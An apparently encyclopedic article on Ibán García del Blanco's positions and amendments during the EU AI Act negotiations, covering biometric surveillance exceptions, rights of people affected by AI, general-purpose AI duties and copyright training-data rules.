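# Ibán García del Blanco's positions during the EU AI Act negotiations, 2021–2024

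## His part in the making of the AI Act

Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish lawyer and Socialist politician, sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024 and was one of the members who negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. His party, the PSOE, belongs to the Socialists and Democrats, Parliament's centre-left group. Before his election he worked in cultural management, and in 2018 he became chairman of Acción Cultural Española, the public body that promotes Spanish culture. ESNS's *Ibán García Del Blanco*, a profile from a Dutch music conference, lists him as his group's coordinator (the member who steers a group's work in a committee) in the Legal Affairs Committee and on Parliament's special committee on AI, which finished in March 2022. Since August 2026 he has been general secretary of AEPO-ARTIS, the association of European performers'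 organisations, so he now speaks about AI and copyright as an advocate for performers.

Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, García del Blanco was rapporteur (the member who drafts a text and steers it to a vote) for Parliament's resolution on the ethics of AI and robotics, adopted on 20 October 2020. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law with binding ethical principles for all AI, and with compliance checks and human oversight for high-risk technologies. It also asked for enforcement by national authorities and a European certificate of ethical compliance. The Commission published its bill six months later and cited the resolution in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The bill was narrower than the resolution because it applied most of its requirements to high-risk systems and left the rest largely to voluntary codes.

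### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out changes to it, and the draft becomes law only if both approve the same text.

Most of Parliament's work on a bill happens in committee. A lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts a report with proposed amendments. Other committees with a stake in the subject may send opinions, each with its own rapporteur. The remaining political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill and negotiate its text. Members table amendments, and the rapporteur and shadows merge what they can into compromises. The committee votes, then the full Parliament. The adopted text is Parliament's mandate for the trilogue, a closed negotiation with the Council and the Commission on the final wording. If they reach a deal,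 Parliament and the Council each vote on the agreed text.

A shadow rapporteur's influence comes from their political group's votes. The rapporteur needs a majority, and the shadow can usually say what would win the group's support, so the shadow can ask for changes in return. A shadow can also table amendments, negotiate compromises and advise colleagues how to vote. But the shadow does not draft the text, cannot veto one that has a majority without the group, and cannot commit the group to something it dislikes. A shadow working on an opinion has even less influence, because the lead committee can normally ignore another committee's suggestions.

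### The bill and its timetable

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, may go on the market only if they meet requirements that include risk management, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems, the Act requires disclosure. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Most remaining uses, such as spam filters, face almost no new obligations.

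That structure was in the Commission's proposal from the start. Presno Linera (2023) points out in *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea* that the proposal did not mention foundation models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT. (Presno Linera, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Oviedo, dedicated the article to García del Blanco.) Parliament added a definition of foundation models to its own text in June 2023. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and sets separate rules for them.

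| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 7 June 2021 | Parliament announces which committees will handle the bill |
| 16 December 2021 | Parliament announces that two committees will lead jointly, with others associated |
| 24 March to 1 April 2022 | Three opinion committees list amendments bearing García del Blanco's name |
| 20 April 2022 | The lead rapporteurs present their draft report |
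| 16 June 2022 | The Culture Committee issues its opinion |
| 5 September 2022 | The Legal Affairs Committee adopts its opinion, 17 votes to 1 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its negotiating position |
| 11 May 2023 | The lead committees adopt their joint report |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position: 499 for, 28 against, 93 abstentions |
| 8 December 2023 | The negotiators reach a deal in trilogue |
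| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The AI Act's provisions apply in stages after its entry into force. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose AI models from August 2025, with later dates for most of the rest. According to the Council of the European Union, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 for a compromise amendment to a regulation revising the Act.

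### Where he stood in the negotiation

García del Blanco was not one of the two rapporteurs, or lead negotiators, for the bill. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary lists them as Brando Benifei, an Italian from García del Blanco's own group, the Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. They represented the two committees that led jointly, one responsible for the internal market and consumer protection and the other for civil liberties, justice and home affairs.

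García del Blanco's formal role was in two of the committees that gave opinions on the Act, Legal Affairs and Culture and Education. Parltrack's *Activities of Ibán García del Blanco related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page in an independent database of Parliament's records, lists him as shadow rapporteur for both. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Pirate Party, was rapporteur for the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022). Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was rapporteur in Legal Affairs.

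He later joined the team that negotiated with the Council. The fullest description of that job is on estrelladura.eu, the website of Estrella Durá, a fellow Spanish Socialist in the Parliament. It presents him as the negotiator for the Legal Affairs Committee and credits that committee with "exclusive competence" over four articles of the draft:

- Article 13, on transparency: users of a high-risk system need enough information to interpret its output and use it properly.
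- Article 14, on human oversight: people must be able to supervise a high-risk system while it runs.
- Article 52, on further transparency duties, which covers chatbots and deepfakes.
- Article 69, on codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk tier.

In the Act as adopted, Articles 13 and 14 kept their numbers, Article 52 became Article 50, and Article 69 became Article 95.

Under Parliament's rules at the time, a bill could have associated committees, each with a claim to the parts of the text closest to its subject. Where an associated committee had exclusive competence, the lead committees had to accept its amendments without a vote. The procedure sheet in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) confirms that the bill had associated committees, but Durá's page is the only source for the four article numbers. The opinion opens with the usual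 request that the lead committees "take into account" its amendments, and the request does not distinguish between articles.

The competence, whatever its exact extent, belonged to the committee, so García del Blanco still had to persuade Voss on those four articles or find a majority without him. Trilogues take place behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot easily separate his contribution to the December 2023 deal from the rest of the team's. Durá's page and the AEPO-ARTIS announcement both place him among the negotiators, but both are friendly sources and neither names a clause that he won or lost in the trilogues.

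### The amendments under his name

The written record is much better for 2022. Parltrack lists 257 amendments to the Act under his name: 169 in Legal Affairs, 59 in Culture and 29 in the industry and research committee. It lists none in the two lead committees, which had about 3,000 amendments before them when they met on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service.

The 257 amendments contain far fewer separate ideas. A passage calling for ethical principles that every AI system should respect appears three times, once in each committee. Dozens of the Legal Affairs amendments follow from a single proposal to replace the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board with a full European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence, which meant changing the name and tasks wherever the Board was mentioned. Others add a few words to a sentence, and one consists entirely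 of the phrase "rules on governance".

The first entry in the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), the list of changes that members proposed in the Legal Affairs Committee, has four signatories, all Socialists and Democrats: García del Blanco, Tiemo Wölken, René Repasi and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques. Parltrack counts that amendment among Wölken's 165 and also includes it in *385 Amendments of René Repasi related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Adding the three men's totals would therefore count this amendment three times. For the same reason, the difference between Tudorache's 361 amendments and García del Blanco's 257 means little.

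Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) describes an opinion that reflects Voss's priorities: exceptions for research and for dealings between businesses, and a clearer division of responsibilities. The opinion also contains a good deal that García del Blanco and his colleagues had asked for in the March amendments, though often in weaker form. They wanted a recital to say that AI brings benefits "if developed in accordance with relevant ethical principles", but the committee's version replaced "ethical" with "general". They wanted codes of conduct to be mandatory; the committee kept them voluntary but adopted much of their list of what a code should cover. The committee also kept the Board, but asked the Commission to consider within three years whether an agency was necessary.

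The adopted law took the same approach on all three points. Codes of conduct are voluntary. There is a Board and, inside the Commission, an AI Office, but no agency. The ethical principles remain only in a recital, as non-binding guidelines.

He had more success with AI literacy. The four Socialists proposed a new article requiring developers and deployers (those who put a system to use) to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy of their staff", taking into account the staff's training and the people on whom the system would be used. Article 4 of the Act as adopted in 2024 follows that paragraph almost word for word, but replaces "developers" with "providers" and softens the duty with the phrase "to their best extent". Of the texts that bear his name, this one is most clearly reflected in the final law. Even here, it is unclear from the record which of the four wrote it, or whether they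 took it from a colleague or an outside adviser.

García del Blanco's signature on a co-signed amendment shows that he was willing to back the text in public on a given date. When the same text appears in several committees, it was probably part of a common plan in his group. His signature does not show that he drafted the text, cared about it more than other amendments, or would have refused to trade it away. Members often ask in committee for more than they expect to get. His vote on the finished opinion might have helped clarify his position, but he does not appear in the roll call of 5 September 2022, which lists Repasi, Wölken and Lara Wolters in favour for the Socialists and Democrats.

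The amendments are good evidence of what he and his colleagues proposed, including a right to an explanation for people affected by AI decisions and labels for AI-generated content, but weaker evidence of what he personally thought most important. They are better evidence of his own priorities where he also argued the same point in his own name. He seldom had occasion to do so in plenary, where Parltrack lists only one speech by him on the bill, on 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament voted on its position.

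## Biometric surveillance and fundamental rights

Remote biometric identification recognises people at a distance by matching their biometric data, usually their faces, against a database. Police can use it live on a camera feed or later on recorded footage. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned live use by police in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions: searching for specific victims of crime, including missing children; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life; and finding people suspected of serious offences. Parliament's political groups argued over those exceptions until June 2023, but García del Blanco took little public part in the dispute.

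### What he said and what he signed

García del Blanco's clearest statement on biometric surveillance comes from an interview before the December 2023 deal. He told Santos Mayo, in *AI, Culture and Future of the European Union*, that digital technology can violate human rights, "particularly in biometric recognition", where it can jeopardise privacy and the integrity of a person's image. He wanted "a preventative approach", but did not say whether that meant a ban. Euronews' *Artificial intelligence must always be designed to benefit humans says MEP* (2021) quotes him as saying that AI must respect "our fundamental rights". The article contrasts his view with mass surveillance in China, but the comparison is in the reporter's words.

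No public statement by García del Blanco has been found on emotion recognition, predictive policing or biometric categorisation, nor any reply to the rights groups that later criticised the Act's exceptions. When he spoke in plenary on 13 June 2023, directly after an EPP member who had defended the exceptions, he did not mention biometrics.

Other members of the Legal Affairs Committee asked for the full ban, according to the European Parliament's list of amendments from March 2022. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, and two colleagues proposed deleting all three exceptions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, went further and proposed banning remote biometric identification in public places by anyone, whether live or not. Melchior and one of those colleagues also tabled a fallback that would keep the exceptions for victims and for threats to life but drop the one for suspects.

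García del Blanco signed none of these. His one amendment to Article 5, which contains the bans, was written with Wölken, Repasi and Leitão-Marques. It said that the bans do not displace prohibitions in other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, and it left the list of banned practices unchanged. A shorter version is now Article 5(8). In practice, this means a surveillance system that the AI Act does not ban can still be illegal under data protection law.

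The Commission's text exempted from its rules foreign police forces that cooperate with European ones under international agreements. The same four members also proposed an amendment to stop European authorities from using banned or restricted systems through such agreements unless the foreign partner adopted similar safeguards. The final Act keeps the exemption, but only for partners that provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

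His absence from the full-ban amendments does not show that he opposed a ban. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* describes a broad consensus for banning biometric recognition already among members of the lead committees at their June 2022 meeting. But this report has to rely on his colleagues for the arguments in favour of a ban.

### The argument over exceptions

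In the plenary debate, Brando Benifei, the Socialist co-rapporteur, argued that the cameras have no proven benefit for public safety but carry proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, especially for women, children and people who are not white (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023).

Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian who spoke for the Socialists and Democrats, told a story about a Pentagon system for detecting humans that failed to detect any of the eight soldiers who tried to fool it. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, some hid under cardboard boxes and one dressed as a tree. Vitanov concluded that people who want to hide from such systems will succeed and innocent people will suffer. But the story is a weak fit for the hardest case, the search for a kidnapped child, because the system was built to detect human figures, not match faces, and a kidnapped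 child is not trying to hide.

Vitanov's point about error is stronger. Suppose a system searching for one child scans 200,000 people in a day and wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000. Police would get about 20 false alerts and at most a few correct ones. These figures are invented, but any search for one person in a large crowd has this problem. The harm depends on what officers do with an alert and on whether the errors fall mostly on particular groups. Vitanov held that a flawed technology is flawed "no matter who uses it", but García del Blanco was more hopeful about bias in general. In an interview on Huawei's website, *Don’t turn AI into a Frankenstein monster, says this EU lawmaker*, he called bias a centuries-old social problem and saw AI as a chance to "expunge" it from technology platforms.

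Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, argued for exceptions. He said that every second counts when a child goes missing, and that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. The EPP wanted live recognition for finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and catching serious criminals, and Lenaers presented this as a return to the Commission's balanced text. His figure is a good argument for speed, but he offered no evidence on whether facial recognition finds children sooner.

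Some opponents would have rejected the exceptions even if the technology worked perfectly. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, said that exceptions always widen, from terrorists and missing children to serious crime and then to other suspects. Marcel Kolaja of the Pirates asked members to imagine the worst politician in their own country holding a "remote control" for such a system.

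The disagreement depends on two questions. The first is factual, whether live recognition finds people whom police would otherwise miss often enough to justify scanning everyone else. The second requires a prediction about whether governments will only rarely use exceptions written for rare emergencies. A member could agree with Lenaers on the first and still vote with Rooken because of the second. Lenaers's three-hour window makes the second concern harder to dismiss, since a system can only help that quickly if the cameras and software are in place before the child disappears.

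### The two votes of 2023

The lead committees voted separately on the ban on 11 May 2023. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reports 58 votes for, 10 against and 36 abstentions, a wider margin than the rapporteurs had expected. The ban would have passed even if everyone who abstained had voted against it.

The EPP tried again in plenary, with amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions. This surprised other groups, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, because the EPP had already obtained a concession allowing police to use biometric identification on recorded footage if a court authorised it. Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused the other groups of putting ideology before safety. On 14 June Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions and adopted its position with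 the ban intact. The S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* listed the ban on live facial recognition among the priorities the group had secured.

### A kidnapped child under both texts

Suppose someone has abducted a girl from a city centre, and police want to compare her photograph with live camera feeds at the railway stations.

Parliament's position banned live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places and made no exception for victims. Police could search recorded footage only to prosecute serious crimes and only after a judge had authorised it (Pingen, 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*).

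Under the Act as adopted they may be able to. The summary on estrelladura.eu states that judicial authorisation "will always be required", but Article 5 is both more permissive than that and more detailed. The police would have to get through these steps:

1. The country must have passed a law that allows this use. The Act permits governments to authorise live recognition but does not oblige them to, and they may set stricter rules.
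2. The search must be strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. A targeted search for a specific abduction victim is one.
3. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must weigh the harm of not using it against the effects on everyone else, and keep to limits on time, place and persons.
4. They must already have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment, a check of the system's effects on people's rights. They must also have registered the system in an EU database, although in an emergency registration can follow.
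5. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve the search in advance. In a justified emergency police can start first, but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
6. They must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. They cannot take a decision that harms someone legally on the strength of a match alone.

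The emergency rule addresses Lenaers's concern about the first three hours if the police completed their impact assessment before the kidnapping. The rule does not exempt them from that assessment.

During the negotiations, the exceptions in the Commission's proposal became narrower in some places and wider in others. For suspects, the number of listed offences fell from 32 to 16, and the required maximum sentence rose from at least three years to at least four. But the first exception, which the Commission had limited to potential victims of crime, including missing children, now covers missing persons in general. A "foreseeable" terrorist threat can also now be enough, provided that it is genuine. The drafting cannot show whether Rooken's prediction was right, because it concerned how governments would behave later.

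Parliament also gave ground on most of its other biometric and policing bans.

| Practice | Parliament's position, June 2023 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Identification on recorded footage | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's prior authorisation | Allowed as a high-risk use. Police searching for a suspect need approval within 48 hours, but not for a first identification based on facts linked to the offence |
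| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Banned, including predictions based on places or past offences | Banned only if the prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Biometric categorisation | Banned for sensitive characteristics, including gender and citizenship status | Banned for inferring a shorter list, including race, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, with an exception for some police uses |

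Emotion recognition is the clearest example of this pattern. The Act bans employers from using software to read workers' moods, but it classifies border guards' use of such software on asylum seekers as high-risk rather than banning it.

### Rights for people affected by AI

García del Blanco's own amendments deal far more with the rights of people affected by AI decisions than with surveillance cameras. One such person might be a job applicant whom a private company turns down after its software, a high-risk system, ranked them low.

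García del Blanco and his three co-signatories wanted anyone affected by an AI system to have a right to an explanation. They also wanted a right to object to important decisions that relied on AI "to a significant degree", even if a human made them. Lagodinsky's version specified what an explanation should contain, including the relative weight of the main factors. Article 86 of the Act keeps the right to an explanation but limits it to decisions that seriously affect people and are based on certain high-risk systems. In such cases, a rejected applicant, for example, can ask the company what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act leaves out the broader right to object, though existing data protection law still restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

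On human oversight, the four asked for a principle that all AI systems should "never undermine or override human autonomy". Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, but it sets concrete requirements. The company's recruiter, for example, must be able to understand the software's limits, disregard its ranking and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police and border authorities, which are the most likely users of such systems.

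Amendments proposed by García del Blanco and his colleagues would have required every system to be traceable and explainable, and would have let governments add national rules on transparency and oversight. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and oversight. Companies using these systems to assess applicants must also tell them so. Governments can still set stricter rules in some areas, such as live biometric identification and the protection of workers, but they don't have the general freedom the amendments would have given them.

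The fundamental rights impact assessment was more clearly a demand of his whole group. Benifei called it "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", Agence Europe reported in June 2022. By then, García del Blanco had co-signed a related but different proposal for a preliminary self-assessment, which every deployer would carry out to learn whether its system was banned or high-risk. Deployers would have had to consider whether people could opt out, whether the outcome was reversible, and whether those affected were in a weak position because of their age, gender or economic circumstances. Neither the Act nor its impact assessment includes that general duty.

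Parliament's 2023 text required companies and public authorities to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. Article 27 of the Act limits this requirement mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public employment service would therefore have to assess software that an ordinary private employer could use to reject job applicants without an assessment.

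The ethical principles became weaker at each stage. The four Socialists listed nine, including privacy, non-discrimination, environmental sustainability and social responsibility, and wanted developers and deployers to demonstrate compliance. Parliament cut the list to six and asked only for best efforts. The final text places them in a recital, so the applicant cannot rely on them as a separate legal right.

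AI literacy did better, since the staff-training duty survived almost verbatim. It is also the only provision here that García del Blanco clearly argued for in his own name. He told Huawei that people need not be experts but should "at least understand generally" what the digital transition involves, and that public institutions could not teach them without help from big companies. The 2022 amendment was similarly broad and would have obliged the EU and its member states to promote literacy through education and retraining, "in view of allowing a democratic control of AI systems". Article 4 kept only the staff-training duty, and the aim of democratic control survives in a recital.

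### Critics of the outcome, and the rules in 2026

Amnesty International said the December 2023 deal set a devastating global precedent by failing to ban live facial recognition outright. It also objected that European companies could still export systems that the Act bans in the EU. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP, argued that the Act's detailed conditions would give governments an instruction manual for introducing biometric mass surveillance.

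In *AI Act*, Melchior defends the result, arguing that Parliament closed the loopholes in the Commission's proposal, so that police need a mandate and cannot spy on everyone indiscriminately. Her 2022 amendments had gone further and sought a "total ban". She is right that the final safeguards are stricter than the Commission's, but the three exceptions Parliament had voted to remove came back, as Amnesty and Breyer point out. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on the national laws that permit live recognition and on how readily courts and other authorities approve requests.

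The bans and their exceptions already apply. The duties for high-risk systems, including transparency, human oversight and the impact assessment, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* records that Parliament's lead committees backed a delay in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and added a ban on "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude images. The full Parliament voted for a compromise text in June.

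The Commission's proposal would also have replaced the duty in Article 4 on companies to ensure AI literacy with a duty on the Commission and the member states to encourage it.

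## General-purpose AI and copyright

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a poem, a contract or a rejection letter, so it is hard to classify under a law that sorts AI by use. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for these models. García del Blanco later said that technologists had told legislators to expect them in five or six years at the earliest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal.

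The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 covered general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out most of the duties later. In June 2023 Parliament wrote duties into the bill. Developers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, and register the model in an EU database. If the model generated text, images or music, they would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. CEDRO, the Spanish society that collects fees for writers and publishers, said at the time that the summary would allow authors to recognise their own work and demand that developers ask permission.

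In *Reglament d'intel·ligència artificial i drets d'autor*, Rubí Puig (2024) describes the AI Act's copyright rules as fragmentary, the result of a late and hasty intervention in what is otherwise a product-safety law. But he expects them to have a significant practical effect.

### Binding rules or self-regulation

García del Blanco's fullest statements on generative AI come from a prologue he signed in September 2023 and a round table in Madrid on 15 March 2024, two days after Parliament approved the Act. The prologue introduces Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), a study of AI risks and how Spain should manage them. In the prologue, he called the generative AI boom a turning point that had made Parliament aware of the need for lasting legislation. He wanted the same binding rules for every company operating in Europe. The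 study recommends treating foundation models like high-risk systems and adding outside audits. He praised it as "an excellent step" but did not take up those proposals.

The prologue also mentions Parliament's bans on live biometric surveillance and on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces as signs of its caution. This is the closest García del Blanco came to a statement on emotion recognition, and it describes Parliament's position without arguing for it.

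In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the risk lies in how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications and leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would have to publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits. They would face no penalties at first, though the EU could introduce some later if companies kept breaking the codes.

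The three governments had a reasonable case. Their approach followed the Act's principle of regulating uses of AI, and detailed rules for the models of 2023 might soon be out of date. France and Germany also hoped that Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, two young European developers, would catch up with much larger American rivals.

García del Blanco treated the proposal as hypocrisy. At a Madrid round table recorded in Instituto de Derecho de Autor's *Intellectual Property and cultural industries in the face of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he recalled that France had once wanted every foundation model in the high-risk category and that Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT. Once national companies were building models, he said, the same governments wanted to give developers medals. His chronology is imprecise, since France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT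 existed. The governments' commercial interest is a reason to scrutinize their argument, but it does not make it wrong.

A better reply to the three governments is that a small firm building a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the Act put duties only on that firm, nobody would have to fix faults in the model itself. But one of García del Blanco's anecdotes supports the governments' worry about rules going out of date. Negotiators had chosen a threshold of computing power to identify the most powerful models. He recalled that the first version would have missed OpenAI's model, because it was more efficient than its competitors, and that they had to add another criterion.

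The final Act combines binding duties with a voluntary code. All providers of general-purpose AI models have two copyright duties. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is open-source and poses no "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models to the category. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

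The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Some have refused to sign, or have signed without the copyright chapter, but the Act's duties still apply to them. The joint paper had proposed penalties only after a code had failed. García del Blanco gave Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, much of the credit for keeping binding duties in the deal.

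### Labels for AI-generated content

In their 2022 amendments, García del Blanco and his colleagues asked for labels on AI-generated content. Article 50 of the Act requires developers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose that it is AI-generated. They must do the same for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

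In Madrid he described the duty as a requirement to label products made with tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which is broader than what the Act says. If someone posts a love poem written by ChatGPT, OpenAI has to mark the output, but the person posting it does not have to add a label.

On artistic works, he was closer to the Act, which requires disclosure that does not spoil the work. He said that if a film uses AI to make Indiana Jones look young, a notice at the beginning or end is enough. He added that a work needs no notice if AI only assists the creative process.

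### What the 2019 directive allows

García del Blanco told the same audience that the AI Act does not in itself protect copyright. National laws and the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market do that, and the directive contains the rule at the centre of the dispute over AI training.

Text and data mining means using software to analyse large amounts of digital material for patterns and other information. The software usually has to copy the material first, which normally requires the rights holder's permission. The directive makes two exceptions. Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose, including profit, unless the rights holder has opted out by reserving the right to mine it. For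 online material, the opt-out should be machine-readable, such as an instruction to web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) or a statement in a site's terms and conditions.

Few people in the cultural sector expected Article 4. Mercedes del Palacio, who moderated the Madrid round table and had taken part in the Council's talks on the directive, recalled that the Commission had proposed an exception only for science. The Dutch delegate then introduced the broader exception without warning, justifying it by pointing to what search engines already did, and only Spain objected. Cristina Perpiñá-Robert, head of the Spanish authors' society SGAE, admitted that the collecting societies had concentrated on other articles and "never looked at Article 4".

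García del Blanco argued that the exception does not cover unauthorised mass scraping to train AI models. He based this on the directive's purpose and history, noting that ChatGPT did not exist when the EU adopted it. He acknowledged that his reading was controversial.

The AI Act, which he helped negotiate, makes that reading harder to defend because it builds on the interpretation he rejected. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models to respect opt-outs made under Article 4, and according to a recital, they need permission to mine works whose owners have opted out. This naturally implies that the exception can cover training on works whose owners have not opted out. His argument about history still has some merit, since legislators who had search engines in mind did not weigh the effects of software that competes with the authors whose work it was trained on.

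He did not want to reopen the directive, because he expected opponents to attack the rest of it. He suggested that the Commission or its AI Office could issue guidance, or that countries could clarify their own laws. He cited Poland, which he said had already excluded AI training from the exception. At that point Poland had only a draft law, and it dropped the exclusion before adopting the law later that year.

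### The two copyright duties

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs. According to a recital, this requirement applies wherever the training took place. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The summary covers all training material, whereas Parliament's 2023 version covered only copyrighted works.

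García del Blanco presented this transparency as the Act's main gain for creators. He said rights holders should be able to find out for themselves whether a developer had used their works, and then seek compensation or ask for the use to stop. He stressed that the copyright duties also apply to open-source models, and that small companies can comply in a proportionate way but are not exempt. He also did not accept that past use should go unpaid just because rights holders had not known about it.

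The summary's value depended on the template, which did not exist in March 2024. The Commission published it on 24 July 2025.

Suppose a singer in Seville has released two albums, which are available on her own small website, where she sells them, and on a large video platform. A new music model produces songs that sound very much like hers, and she opens the summary of its training data to find out why.

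| What she wants to know | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Did the company train on audio? | Yes or no, with a broad range for the amount |
| Did it use public datasets? | The names of the large ones, and a general description of the others |
| Did it scrape the video platform? | The platform's name, if it is among the top 10 per cent of scraped domains by volume of content |
| Did it scrape her own website? | Probably nothing, because a small site is unlikely to be on that list |
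| Did it pay for any music? | Whether it has licences for audio, but not with whom |
| Did it respect opt-outs? | A description of its measures, and the period when its crawlers were collecting |
| Did it use her recordings? | No answer |

The dates may be the most useful item. If she put an opt-out on her website in 2023 and the crawlers began collecting in 2024, she can ask the company how it handled her opt-out. If she opted out only afterwards, the company can argue that Article 4 allowed the copying. If the company has signed the code's copyright chapter, she can also use the complaint procedure it requires.

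In its training-data summary, a smaller developer has to list only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer. If the model came out before August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to publish a summary. If a musician has signed her recording rights over to a label, the label decides whether to opt out. García del Blanco's test was whether rights holders could find out if a developer had used their works. The summary template gives the musician clues, but she would still have to prove the use herself.

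### Too much for developers, too little for creators

Developers object that a detailed summary would be burdensome and expose trade secrets. The choice and mixture of training data affect how good a model is, so a full list would help competitors copy it. A complete list of copyrighted works would also be hard to compile. Copyright arises without registration, so there is no register for a company to check billions of scraped files against. In Madrid, García del Blanco conceded part of this, saying that some proposed solutions were technically complicated when a model processes "millions and millions" of items, and that he did not know how to organise fair payment.

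Perpiñá-Robert was more confident, saying that collecting societies already identify music work by work on platforms that carry millions of tracks and could do the same with AI. That is plausible for a streaming service's catalogue, where every track has a title and an owner, but less so for an unlabelled audio file from an old website. The trade-secret objection is also weaker if the list goes only to a trusted public office, which then tells rights holders about their own works.

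On 6 March 2024 García del Blanco hosted seven European film directors at a round table in Parliament. *Defensa de los derechos de autores y cineastas en la era digital* (2024), an account by the Basque government's Brussels office, Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea, records that they thanked him for defending film-makers' rights in the drafting of the Act. They also told him that the Act did not protect them enough. Because he had organised the event, their criticism is better evidence of their views than their thanks.

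A week later, a coalition of publishers, producers and authors' societies welcomed Parliament's vote in a statement that IFPI Latin America published as *Ley sobre inteligencia artificial aprobada por el Parlamento Europeo* (2024). The coalition called the new duties a first step. It asked for a template detailed enough to let its members enforce their rights, and for a formal role in writing it.

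At the Madrid round table, Lara Chaguaceda of Spain's Ministry of Culture raised the more basic problem that a summary appears only after training, when a song cannot be removed from the model on request. She concluded that licences might work for future training, but that a right to payment would be more practical for past use. Perpiñá-Robert also wanted payment for past use, but insisted that authors must be able to refuse future use. García del Blanco did not choose between these approaches, but suggested that the AI Office should bring rights holders and AI companies together to seek a collective agreement.

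### Parliament's 2026 resolution

On 10 March 2026, two years after approving the AI Act, Parliament concluded that copyright law was "insufficient to address the challenge" of licensing works for generative AI. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Axel Voss, the EPP member who had drafted the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the Act, also drafted the resolution (Cineuropa, *El Parlamento Europeo envía un mensaje claro*). García del Blanco had left Parliament before the vote.

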